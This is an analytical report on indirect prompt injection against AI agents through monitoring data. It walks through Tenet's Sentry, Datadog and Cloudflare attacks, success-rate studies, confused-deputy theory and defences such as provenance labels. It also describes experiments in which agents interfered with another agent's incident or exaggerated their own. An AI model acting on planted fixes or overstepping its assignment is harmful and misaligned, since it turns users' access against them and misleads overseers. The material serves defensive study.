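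Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could read the agent's response before trying again. Someone writing to a firewall log would rarely have these advantages. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single exchange. However, an attacker might not always need such detailed knowledge, because one template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

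The scenarios involved online shopping, healthcare, finance, home automation, software development and web dashboards, but the organisers did not list security monitoring. The closest match to security monitoring is probably the group in which text arrived through tool output, as it would from an MCP server. Attacks succeeded most often in that group, at 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

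### The newest models

Anthropic's recent models have done better. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 system card, the safety report published with a model, that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. In September, it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of November's release, explains that Mythos and Fable are two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards.

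Some reported rates are very low. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the June system card, reports that attackers who adapted their methods succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 in coding tests, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, gives a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.1% across 19 scenarios. The rate for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark was about 18%.

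GPT-4o's 96% failure rate therefore isn't a good estimate for today's best models. But none of these figures measures attacks through telemetry separately. Anthropic groups its agent safety tests for Claude Opus 5 under malicious coding and computer use, influence operations, and prompt injection, with no separate group for logs or alerts. The results also come from one developer, and the competition gives little reason to think they apply to other companies' models.

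The type of planted text may also matter. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September system card, identifies accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. That finding comes from a general test of the model's behaviour, not from attacks through tool output. Still, false claims of authority worked best in Pandey and Bhujang's labelling tests, so it would be useful to test the newest models against them in realistic logs.

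### The effect of repeated attempts

A low success rate offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
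| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

At the 0.5% attack success rate measured for Opus 4.5 in the competition, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. The imaginary shop's firewall blocked several thousand requests in one night, and sending them cost almost nothing.

The calculation should count an attempt only if an agent reads the text. A thousand poisoned records are hardly a thousand independent attempts if an agent looks at only a small sample or receives them all together. Sending the same text again may also get the same refusal. Each failure leaves evidence in the log that could prompt an investigation, although an anonymous sender can switch to another address.

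Real success rates also vary between targets. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 but succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and each scenario received an equal share of attempts, only about seven scenarios would have had no successful attacks, rather than 24. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some attacks were close to impossible while others were much easier than the average implies.

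The Mythos Preview results also suggest that the formula can overstate the danger. If each independent attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but according to the digest, the measured rate after 100 attempts was still near zero. An attacker may gain little by repeating a failed approach against a sufficiently robust model. In the competition, however, successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

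An attacker can also try many organisations instead of attacking one repeatedly. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, even if the attempts are not independent. At a rate of 0.5%, text read by agents at 10,000 organisations would succeed at 50 on average, and the attacker wouldn't need to know in advance which ones.

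## Attacks shown on agents connected to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare

Most of the experiments described so far used test applications or simulated tools. In 2026 Tenet Security, an Israeli startup, attacked commercial coding agents through platforms that many companies use. Its June disclosure, Agentjacking, covered Sentry. In August it presented attacks through Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, which it called Ghostjacking. In each attack, an outsider wrote text that a platform recorded, a developer or analyst asked an agent to look into it, and an agent used that person's access to do what the outsider wanted.

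### A false error report in Sentry

The attacker first needs a website's DSN, Sentry's public ingest key. They can copy it from the site's code or find one with a search engine for internet-connected machines, according to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). They then use the key to send Sentry a fake crash report.

The attacker puts Markdown in the false report's error message and in the names of some other fields. Infosecurity Magazine explains that when Sentry's MCP server returns the report to an agent, this text looks the same as Sentry's own template. Under a "Resolution" heading, the attacker recommends a command that downloads and runs a package from npm, a public registry where anyone can publish JavaScript software.

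The attack takes effect only when a developer asks a coding agent to fix the project's unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches the false report, treats the resolution as advice and runs the command.

| Step | Who or what does it | Permission used |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the false error | The attacker | Sentry's permission for anyone with the public key to send events |
| Store the error | Sentry | Its own |
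| Ask for a fix | The developer | Their own |
| Fetch the error | The agent | The developer's access to the Sentry project |
| Download and run the package | The agent | The developer's account on the computer |
| Read secrets and send them out | The package | The developer's account on the computer |

The attacker uses only the permission to submit an error, and everything after that happens with someone else's permissions. Tenet's test package was harmless, but a malicious one could have stolen cloud passwords, GitHub access tokens and the addresses of private code repositories. Developers often have access to much more than their own laptops, so an attacker could use the stolen information to reach a company's source code or the systems that build and release its software.

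Tenet calls this an "Authorized Intent Chain" because, as quoted in Hackread's *Agentjacking*, "Every action in the chain is authorized". Endpoint protection would record a developer's agent installing a package, which is routine in many companies. Zerberos Blog overstates the authorisation when it lists "running a shell command the developer asked for" among the authorised steps. The developer's account allowed the command, but the developer had asked only for a bug fix and may not have seen the command.

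### What the June figures count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable Sentry keys, saw more than 100 agents act on its fake errors, and reported an 85% success rate. These figures come from different kinds of evidence.

The 2,388 organisations had keys that would accept a false event. According to Forkast, Tenet found them through passive reconnaissance, so the count doesn't show how many had connected an agent to Sentry, and many may not have. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) adds that 71 of the organisations had websites in the top million of the Tranco ranking.

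The 100 agents are stronger evidence because they belonged to real organisations. One of them, according to Hackread, was a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet called this controlled testing, which seems to mean that it controlled the package, since it did not control the developers or their computers. Dividing 100 by 2,388 to get 4% would not give the attack's success rate, because some of the 2,388 organisations may never have received a false error, and in others no developer may have asked an agent to look at one.

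Reports disagree about which agents the 85% covers. Infosecurity Magazine applies it to the most popular coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Forkast applies it to Claude Code alone. Callahan describes it as the rate across more than 100 organisations. That is hard to believe, because Tenet could tell when an outside agent ran its package but would have had trouble counting the agents that read the false error and ignored it. The figure more likely comes from agents that Tenet ran itself.

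An 85% success rate is plausible for this kind of planted text, though, because Pasquini and colleagues had reached 90% with false diagnoses in their own test applications. In both cases, the planted text offered a solution to the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

### Agents that ignored a warning

The agents ran Tenet's package even when instructed in their prompts to ignore untrusted data, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that when an agent finds what looks like a real problem, it reasons its way to a fix and treats that fix as the result of its own investigation. On his account, a warning about outside data then has no effect because the agent no longer connects the fix with an outside source.

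This is a guess about how the models reason, though it fits what Pasquini and colleagues saw when an agent looked up a server's version and added it to the attacker's false explanation. A simpler problem is that the warning doesn't specify which parts of the error report to believe. The agent can't ignore the whole report, because the developer wants the agent to use it.

Warnings appeared more effective in tests by Shayoni and colleagues, where adding one prevented most unsafe actions, although one of the three models still chose them more than half the time. Neither The Next Web nor Infosecurity Magazine gives a separate success rate for attacks on the agents that Tenet warned, so it is unclear whether Tenet's warning had no effect or stopped only some attacks. Tenet included a similar warning in agent-jackstop, its free hardening tool, along with stricter limits on what an agent can do.

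### A blocked request that changed a domain

The August Cloudflare attack follows the same path as the sentence in the imaginary shop's firewall log, but here the agent that reads the log can also change the shop's settings.

The attacker sends the shop's website a request that one of Cloudflare's managed rules will block. The request's browser-name field contains text that imitates a security scanner's output and describes a false problem with the shop's DNS records. These public records tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain. Cloudflare blocks the request, returns an error and logs the text.

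Later, the analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. Tenet's demonstration used a Cursor agent with separate permissions to read Cloudflare data and to make changes through Cloudflare's general-purpose MCP server, according to SC Media. The agent read the false finding and, to "fix" it, changed the domain's DNS address record and added an alias (CNAME) record. Web traffic and email could then go to the attacker. In Infosecurity Magazine's account, the agent reports the issue as resolved.

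The attacker again had very little permission. Anyone can send a request to a public website, and Cloudflare had blocked this one. Cloudflare wrote the log under its own authority. The agent read it with the analyst's access and made the DNS change with write access that someone had granted when connecting the agent.

This could be worse for the shop than the break-in the firewall prevented. Customers who typed the correct address would arrive at the attacker's website and might enter their passwords or card numbers there. Emails to the shop, including password resets for its other accounts, could also go to the attacker. Visitors would no longer pass through the firewall, even though it would still be running.

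Unlike Agentjacking, this attack also doesn't require an outside program to run on anyone's computer. The agent only makes a change that Cloudflare's tools offer, so a company that banned every unfamiliar npm package could still lose its domain. TechSpective lists Cloudflare among the platforms with a public write key, but the attacker doesn't need one. According to SC Media, they only have to trigger the block.

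Tenet also tried the attack on Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, and it worked nine times out of ten. If that means exactly ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Even the low end would be alarming for an action that can redirect a company's customers. But the figure applies to one model in one set-up, and Anthropic's newer models might resist the attack better.

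### False log entries in Datadog

For Datadog, the researchers again looked for public keys and found more than 2,700 client tokens in web page source and in the headers that tell browsers where to report certain problems. One organisation may have several tokens, so the number of organisations may be lower.

An attacker with a token can add a log entry that describes a fake error and a fix for it. Tenet presented its entry as an "urgent diagnostic" alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent read the entry and ran a command that downloaded the researchers' package. SecurityWeek reports that the attack took cloud credentials and other secrets from the agent's environment.

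The permissions were much the same as in Agentjacking. The public token let the attacker write the entry, the engineer's Datadog access let the agent read it, and the engineer's account let the package run. SC Media identifies the model as Sonnet 4.6, also used in the Cloudflare trials, but neither outlet gives a success rate for the Datadog attack.

### Seer's recommendation

Tenet's second Sentry attack involved two agents. It began with another false error. Seer, Sentry's error-analysis agent, then passed on the attacker's "resolution" as its own finding.

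The coding agent, Cursor, had requested Seer's analysis through Sentry's MCP server. It ran the recommended command, which installed the attacker's package, according to SC Media. The researchers called this "agent-to-agent lateral movement", after the security term for using one compromised machine to reach another. They said the attack could also affect OpenAI's Codex.

Seer needed only its access to the project's errors to read the attacker's text. It had no access to the developer's laptop, but Cursor did, and Cursor received the text as a recommendation from Sentry's software.

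In the Seer attack, one agent read the error and another ran the command, which doesn't quite fit Tenet's own summary of its findings. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that the three platforms "are the same shape", because in each case a single AI both takes in outsiders' text and has the power to act. That was true of the Cloudflare and Datadog demonstrations. Jeff Brown of the research firm IANS also sees the danger in a single agent that can both read a security log and change production systems. Splitting those jobs between two agents would stop the Cloudflare attack only if the acting agent did not treat the reading agent's conclusions as instructions.

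### Rehearsing an attack in private

Tenet also had one AI agent develop an attack on another. The two ran in separate sessions with no shared memory. Each refusal gave the attacking agent a clue about wording that might work, and the target eventually carried out the attack.

Failed attacks normally leave evidence in the victim's logs, but an attacker who can buy access to the same coding agent can test attacks privately until one works, then send the victim only that one. The attack might not work as well on the victim's agent, which may have different instructions, tools and permissions.

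The researchers said that an attacker who succeeds once could also leave a backdoor in the agent's settings, memory or tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Deleting the poisoned log entry would not remove the backdoor.

### How many companies are vulnerable

Infosecurity Magazine opened its August article on Ghostjacking by stating that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This is probably the least reliable claim about Ghostjacking. It appears to rest on the article's figures that 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, but a company can use either product without connecting an agent to it, or can give its agents read-only access.

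Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare MCP set-up that might be open to attack, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. The 48 also included a global payments provider and a leading AI laboratory. The count does not mean that Tenet changed these organisations' DNS records.

Coverage of the DEF CON talk gives much larger numbers. Callahan reports that about 27% of Fortune 1000 companies, or roughly 270, were exposed through Cloudflare's MCP integration. Forkast gives an estimate of more than 15,000 organisations worldwide. Neither account explains how Tenet got from 48 identified organisations to these totals. The 48 may well be too low, because outsiders can't easily see which agents a company has connected, but the larger estimates need a published method before anyone should rely on them.

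### The companies' replies

Tenet notified Sentry of Agentjacking on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but decided against a fundamental fix, saying it was "technically not defensible". Callahan reports that by 12 June Sentry had added a filter that blocked a specific piece of text from Tenet's demonstration.

The filter would stop someone who copied that text exactly, but an attacker could word it differently. In August, Tenet presented the Seer attack, which also began with a false Sentry error, but it may have been tested before the filter existed.

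Sentry has a good argument about its ingest endpoint, the address that receives error reports, because it can't reliably tell an invented crash from a real one. The argument is weaker for the MCP server, which presents a stranger's text to an agent, and for Seer, which can repeat that text as a recommendation. Sentry runs both, and though it may not be able to make either completely safe, it has more control over them than over what strangers send.

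Tenet also reported its findings to Cloudflare and Datadog in June. Before the August talk, Tenet said that everything fixable had been fixed and that the platforms acknowledged they could not fix the remaining problem on their end. The articles in SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine include no statement from either company and don't identify any change either one made.

In October, Cloudflare described its own alert-reading agents, which are part of its Managed Defense service. Cloudflare (2026) says that ordinary software, separate from the model, collects the evidence. An attacker's words could still be part of that evidence, but the agents' recommendations go to human analysts. This arrangement is more cautious than the one Tenet attacked, though it doesn't show what Cloudflare thinks of Tenet's findings.

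Anthropic fixed a different flaw that Tenet had found in Claude Desktop, its assistant for personal computers. A poisoned document supplied the attacker's own access token, and Claude Desktop's network filter accepted the token, which let data leave a supposedly closed environment. Anthropic could fix this because the filter should have rejected the token. The three articles contain no comparable reply about the telemetry attacks from Anthropic, OpenAI or the company behind Cursor.

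Sternberg told TechSpective that AI agents lack an agreement like the one cloud providers and their customers eventually reached about who secures what. Anthropic doesn't know enough about a customer's business to judge every action, and Sentry can't see what an agent does with its data. That leaves much of the decision to the customer, who chose to connect the platform to an agent with command-line access and can disconnect either one.

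Callahan notes that Agentjacking has no CVE, the catalogue number that security teams use to check whether they need a patch. A team that relies on CVEs could have every product up to date and still be open to the attack.

### Tenet's commercial interest

Tenet sells protection against this kind of attack. It published Agentjacking on 9 June, and Riley (2026) reported the company's launch about a week later in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*. Tenet had raised $6 million for software that predicts and blocks harmful actions by agents. Its sales sheet introduces the product with the term "Agentjacking".

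Tenet's commercial interest matters most when judging its advice and its claims about scale. Tenet concluded that the attack can now be caught only "at the agent's runtime", meaning while the agent is working, which is where its product operates. Its demonstrations don't establish that this is the only option. In the Cloudflare case, for example, the customer could have withheld permission to change DNS records before the agent started.

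There is less reason to doubt that the attacks work than to doubt their exact success rates, because Sentry acknowledged the problem and the steps rely on documented features of the products. The success rates need independent tests, preferably with several current models and agents that have realistic permissions.

### Whether criminals have used these attacks

As of December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal taking control of an agent through telemetry. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, an assessment by another AI security vendor, describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests and finds no verified damage to customers. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, also mentions no actual incidents, but it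 is weak evidence because it dates from June and an AI system wrote the summary.

Tenet says the technique worked on agents at real organisations in its June tests, which researchers ran with a harmless package. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New "Agentjacking" Attack* attributes the takeovers to testing, though its title could easily describe a criminal campaign.

A case from October comes closer to a real attack. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a file of instructions for coding agents in a customer's Downloads folder. The file told an agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security said it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, attacks using similar files succeeded against Codex and Claude Code.

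Whoever wrote the file apparently wanted to make a coding agent install malware, as an Agentjacking attacker would. But they used a kind of file that agents check for instructions, whereas an error report is only supposed to be evidence. The case suggests that someone is interested in attacking coding agents, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so through a monitoring platform.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because a victim might not recognise one. Brown warned in the IANS article of "attribution collapse", where a company can't establish who is responsible for an action an agent took with a person's credentials. If the imaginary shop's agent used the analyst's account, the record of the DNS change might show only her name. To find the real cause, an investigator would have to connect the change to a request the firewall had blocked, perhaps days earlier,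 and would probably need a record of what the agent had read in between.

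## Whose permission is misused, and whether "confused deputy" is the right name

If the analyst may edit the shop's DNS records at any time and connected the agent herself, a log that lists her as the person who changed them is accurate in one respect, because the permission was hers. In Hardy's story, by contrast, the customer who ran the compiler had no right to touch the billing file. Security writers use "confused deputy" for both situations, but a fix that works for one may not help with the other.

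### The compiler and the blocked request

| | Tymshare's compiler | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Permission | Licence to write in SYSX | The analyst's right to edit DNS records |
| Who starts the deputy | A customer | The analyst |
| Who steers it | The same customer | A stranger whose web request the firewall blocked |
| What that person supplies | A file name, where the compiler expects one | A false finding, in the browser-name field |
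| What the access check sees | A program with a licence for SYSX | An account with the right to edit DNS records |
| Could the person who started it have done this directly? | No | Yes |

In both cases, the access check confirms that the deputy has permission but does not trace where the idea for the action came from.

The important difference is that the same person started and steered the compiler, while at the shop the analyst started the agent and the stranger steered it. Tymshare's first repair, letting the compiler act on its user's authority, would not help at the shop, because the analyst's authority already covers the change. The agent would have to act on the stranger's authority, so it would need to know that the stranger had suggested the change.

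Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority, whereas the shop's agent has one source of authority and two sources of instructions.

### Who counts as the requester

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how permissions should pass between programs, formally defines a confused deputy by four conditions. A user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. Hardy's customer and compiler meet all four.

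If the analyst is the user, the blocked request fails the first condition, because she has the privilege. If the stranger is the user, the first two conditions and the last hold. The third is doubtful, because the stranger sent a request to a website, which refused it, and may not have known the shop had an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the ways agents differ from Hardy's operating system, in that the hostile request arrives inside a document, email or tool result and nobody explicitly calls the deputy.

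Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, settle the question by requiring the user to be logged in. They write *R* for the set of permissions, so that (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means *a* may access *b*. A confused deputy then occurs when an authenticated user starts a task in which the agent accesses a target, and

(user, target) ∉ *R*, but (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

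In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers using its own access.

The blocked request doesn't meet this definition. The authenticated user is the analyst, and (analyst, DNS records) is in *R*. The stranger never logged in, so the stranger's permissions don't count under the definition. If the shop had connected the agent through a shared account with more power than the analyst's own, the same sentence in the same log would produce a confused deputy in this narrow sense. Whether the label applies therefore depends on which account the agent uses, which the attacker can't see.

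Siu and colleagues would classify the shop's case as indirect prompt injection, which they define by two conditions: an instruction that led to the action came from an unauthenticated source, and the action did not serve the user's task. The case meets the second condition because changing a DNS record doesn't serve a request to review blocked traffic.

The first condition holds only if someone attributes the browser name to the stranger. In the paper's example of a cooking assistant, the pantry database is an authenticated source and a recipe blog is not. A security platform looks much more like the pantry database. If the agent's software attributes the whole log entry to Cloudflare, the stranger's sentence is treated as coming from an authenticated source and no longer counts as an injection, although the action would still fail the test of whether it serves the task.

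The framework is also inconsistent about outside instructions that serve the task. In one example, a recipe page tells the assistant which payment card to use for the ingredients. The paper calls this a violation, yet the purchase serves the task, and the paper's combined formula accepts any unauthenticated instruction whose action serves the task. Attackers who plant false repairs target this gap, since a repair looks like what the developer asked for. No agent's judgment is perfect enough to always recognize that installing a stranger's package repairs nothing.

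A formal definition can also be wide enough to include the stranger. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, counts any request that helped cause the action, whether through a direct call, a queue, a database or a long delay. The deputy was confused if that request did not carry the privilege and the deputy had it independently. The stranger's web request easily meets these conditions.

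### The wider sense

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, use the term in this wider sense, for an agent that a less privileged source has steered into misusing its legitimate authority. They acknowledge that this differs from Hardy's traditional case, in which it is unclear which party the deputy serves, because here it is unclear what that party intended. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it more briefly: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

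The experiment has no permission mismatch. A user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The assistant's software fetches the page's title and description automatically, and the researchers hid instructions there to send private data to their server. The user was entitled to see the data, and the assistant was entitled to make web requests. Over 480 runs with a small open model, the attack succeeded about 89% of the time. Of the successful attacks, 95% got past checks on the assistant's final reply, which looked harmless because the data left in a web request the user never saw. The researchers placed the private data directly in the model's input and did not clean the page text, so the success rate is weak evidence of how a well-built product would perform.

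David C also defines a confused deputy broadly, as a system that someone coerces into performing a function that benefits an attacker, typically by making a privileged request for a less privileged party. His main argument is that developers can remove a classical confused-deputy flaw but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of one in a language model. He suggests that a job may not suit a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His term "inherently confusable" therefore describes the model itself, and it applies whoever started the task.

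This wider sense of Hardy's term is much older than AI agents, though one might object that it stretches the term to cover any successful trick. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, written just after researchers announced the clickjacking attack, applies the term to web browsers. After someone logs in to a webmail site, the browser attaches their login cookie to every request it sends there, including requests that another website's page triggers. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page uses this to send a command under the user's authority. In clickjacking, it places an invisible button under the user's mouse.

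A browser user is allowed to delete their own email, just as the analyst is allowed to edit her own DNS records, but a third party who never logged in supplies the instruction. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, also count both browser attacks as prevalent examples of the confused deputy problem. Siu and colleagues' definition would exclude these attacks if it were extended to browsers.

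So "confused deputy" is a reasonable name for the blocked-request attack, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the old repairs will work. Websites usually defend against request forgery by putting an unguessable secret in their own forms. A hostile page can't include the secret, so its request fails. But an agent given a secret for the DNS tool would supply it once the false finding had led it to make the change.

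### Running the agent as its user

The standard fix for the narrow problem is to give the agent only the permissions of the person it is working for. The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately flawed medical assistant to show why. Its tool for fetching a patient's history by number did not check who was asking, so a patient could retrieve someone else's record.

Quarkslab then told the model, in its standing instructions, to show only the logged-in patient's records. The direct request failed, but a hidden comment in an uploaded research document still got the other patient's data out. Quarkslab then changed the tool to compare the requested patient number with the login session and refuse if they differed. This worked even after Quarkslab went back to the weaker instructions. A simpler version took no patient number from the model.

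This check fully solves the salary and patient-record cases, because it doesn't depend on the model understanding who may see what. But if the hidden comment had asked the assistant to do something harmful with the patient's own record, the check would have allowed it. The Cloudflare and Sentry attacks work this way, because both stay within the permissions of the person who started the agent.

Using the person's own permissions is still worthwhile because it stops an attacker from gaining more access than that person has, although people on security teams often have a lot of access.

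### What capabilities leave open

Hardy's capabilities do better than user permissions because the deputy must present a particular token for each action. To test the limits of this protection, Rajani and colleagues designed a tiny programming language in 2016 in which every memory location has an owner and a rule determines whose code may write to it. In the capability version, code can never obtain a token it has no right to use, which stops Hardy's attack.

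They proved that other confused-deputy attacks still succeed, because the deputy may already hold the token legitimately. Gallo summarises three forms. The attacker may control a value that the deputy writes, or a condition that decides which write the deputy makes. In the third form, a token can already be in stored data, and the deputy later uses it under the attacker's influence.

Suppose the shop's agent holds a capability for the DNS records. The stranger doesn't need to supply or even name it. The false finding persuades the agent that a record needs repair, which gives the stranger control over a condition, and it can suggest the new address, which gives the stranger control over a value. Capabilities would help if the analyst gave the agent only a token for reading logs. But if she asked it to review the blocked requests and fix whatever was wrong, it would also need the token for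 the DNS records, and the untrusted text could then influence which token it used.

Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities stop every confused-deputy attack, but they say these would make their language useless for almost all practical purposes. Their better solution is to record everyone who affected a value, including anyone who affected the decision to write it, and block the write if any of them lacked the right to make it. They proved that this stops the attacks in every program in their language.

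Gallo's rule has much the same effect. If several earlier events led to an action, the action may use only the permissions that all of them carried. Writing *C*(*e*) for the permissions available to event *e*, an event with two causes *a* and *b* must satisfy

*C*(*e*) ⊆ *C*(*a*) ∩ *C*(*b*).

The analyst's request carries the right to edit DNS records but the stranger's web request does not, so the intersection of their permissions excludes that right and the system refuses the change. Any exception requires a separate, explicitly authorised step, such as the analyst's approval.

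David C recommends an informal version, which he takes from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. This would have stopped the Cloudflare attack, but it is severe for a security team, because an agent that had read one blocked request could no longer make any changes, even sensible ones. Gallo's proof also assumes a complete record of what caused what, and a SIEM loses part of that record when it merges a visitor's text into a general "message" field.

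### Tools that accept any well-formed argument

Common agent software falls short of such rules. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. The title's "capability gates" are lists of the tools an agent may use, not Hardy's tokens. The paper looks at what happens after the model has chosen a tool and filled in the arguments, but before the tool runs.

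LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right format, and runs it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes the arguments on. Stripe's toolkit limits the agent to certain actions and to whatever its access key permits, then forwards the amount or customer the model chose. By default, none of them checks whether the values the model chose are authorised. A format check will reject a malformed account number but accept an attacker's valid one.

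Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a mock shop, using a fixed output in place of a compromised model. The output was a request to send the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's default code made the change. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, refused it because the account was not on a list the operator had written without the model's input. Another model then spent 40 rounds trying to get past ScopeGate and was shown the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed.

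These findings concern defaults. Developers can add approval steps to these frameworks, and Stripe's remote service may run checks that its public code doesn't show. Mellafe Zuvic does not call the gap a vulnerability in any of the products. But a developer who relies on the defaults lets the model supply both the request and the evidence that someone authorised it.

How often that matters depends on the model. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. Wording mattered too. Google's small Gemma 3 model never obeyed a crude demand, but attempted the same action 57% of the time when the text presented it as necessary for the task.

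Mellafe Zuvic calls this the classic confused-deputy pattern, but it is classic only in the wider sense, because a merchant is allowed to change their own payout account. Checking argument values works in either sense because the check does not depend on who makes the request. However, someone must know the right values beforehand, which is easier for a payout account than for a DNS record that an engineer is repairing during an outage.

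### Permission and assignment

Agents also misuse permissions when nobody has planted instructions for them to follow. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes what a system lets an agent do from what someone has assigned it to do. An engineer with production access who restarts another team's server without being asked has made an unauthorised change, even though no software blocked it.

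One of Kanchi's experiments simulated a security team's incident queue. Two agents competed for a single escalation slot, and each had a deadline to resolve the one incident assigned to it in writing. Their shared role, however, let either agent alter any incident. Out of 40 runs per model, an agent interfered with the other's incident in 27 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 with DeepSeek V3.2 and 3 with GLM-5.

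The experiment gave the agents a reason to interfere, since each was rewarded for doing better than the other. In a separate test on a software release system, no agent interfered unless the prompt explicitly listed the harmful action as an option, even though the tool for it was always available. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 didn't interfere in any of their 100 runs across the two settings. The rates therefore don't predict what an ordinary security agent would do, but they show that some models will break a written rule that isn't technically enforced.

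Kanchi's distinction describes the blocked-request attack regardless of who the requester was. The agent had permission to edit DNS records, but its assignment was to review blocked requests, so software that enforced the assignment would have refused the edit. Such software would probably not have stopped Agentjacking, because the developer had assigned the agent to fix errors, and fixing errors often involves installing packages.

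In the incident queue, having software refuse every action on another agent's incident stopped all the interference. The number of runs in which the other agent missed an avoidable deadline fell to zero, from 15 with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 with DeepSeek. But some agents still exaggerated the severity of their own incident to take the slot, which their assignment allowed. An attacker could exploit the same gap by planting text that persuades an agent to mark an intrusion as harmless. If assessing that alert is the agent's job, it would not exceed its permissions or its assignment.

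### When the platform is a deputy too

In the Cloudflare attack, the platform was a channel. It used its permission to write its own log as intended, and the stranger gained only an entry in that log. The agent was the deputy, because it had the right to change the domain. Sentry's ingest endpoint is also a channel.

Seer was a deputy in the wider sense, not just a channel, because it issued an analysis in Sentry's name for the attacker. A stranger can submit an error to Sentry but cannot issue such an analysis. However, Seer gave the attacker Sentry's credibility, which no access check protects. Cursor then acted as a second deputy and misused the developer's permission.

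*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which an agent without permission to do something asks an agent that has permission to do it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. It notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The Seer attack fits this only loosely, because Seer was answering Cursor, not asking it to do anything.

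Some failures between agents are fairly simple to fix. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a user who lets one agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had given it only read access. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. If the request had included the read-only limit, the finance agent's software could have refused it.

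That repair wouldn't have helped Cursor, because the developer had asked for a fix and set no limit that ruled out installing a package. The problem was instead that Cursor had no indication that the recommended resolution came from an error report anyone could have written. Seer had received that information but hadn't passed it on.

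## Labelling where text came from

Seer could have passed on the origin of its recommendation in a provenance label, which stays attached to a piece of text and records who wrote it or how far to trust it.

Developers can put the label in the prompt and rely on the model to notice it, or they can train the model to give labelled text less authority. The strongest arrangement keeps the labels outside the model, in software that checks them before every action, because that check can still work after the text has fooled the model.

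### Marks inside the prompt

The simplest way to mark untrusted text is to put a pair of tags around it. In Pandey and Bhujang's labelling tests, this helped a good deal against false authority but not at all against imitated structure. An attacker who guesses the closing tag can also include it in the text, so that whatever follows appears to come from outside the marked region.

In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed "spotlighting", which includes two ways round this. One puts a special character between all the words of the untrusted text, so there is no closing marker for an attacker to forge. The other encodes the whole text, for example in Base64, so a false heading or closing tag looks like the rest of the encoded text. But the model still has to decode and understand the text to use it, and a false diagnosis is just as persuasive once decoded.

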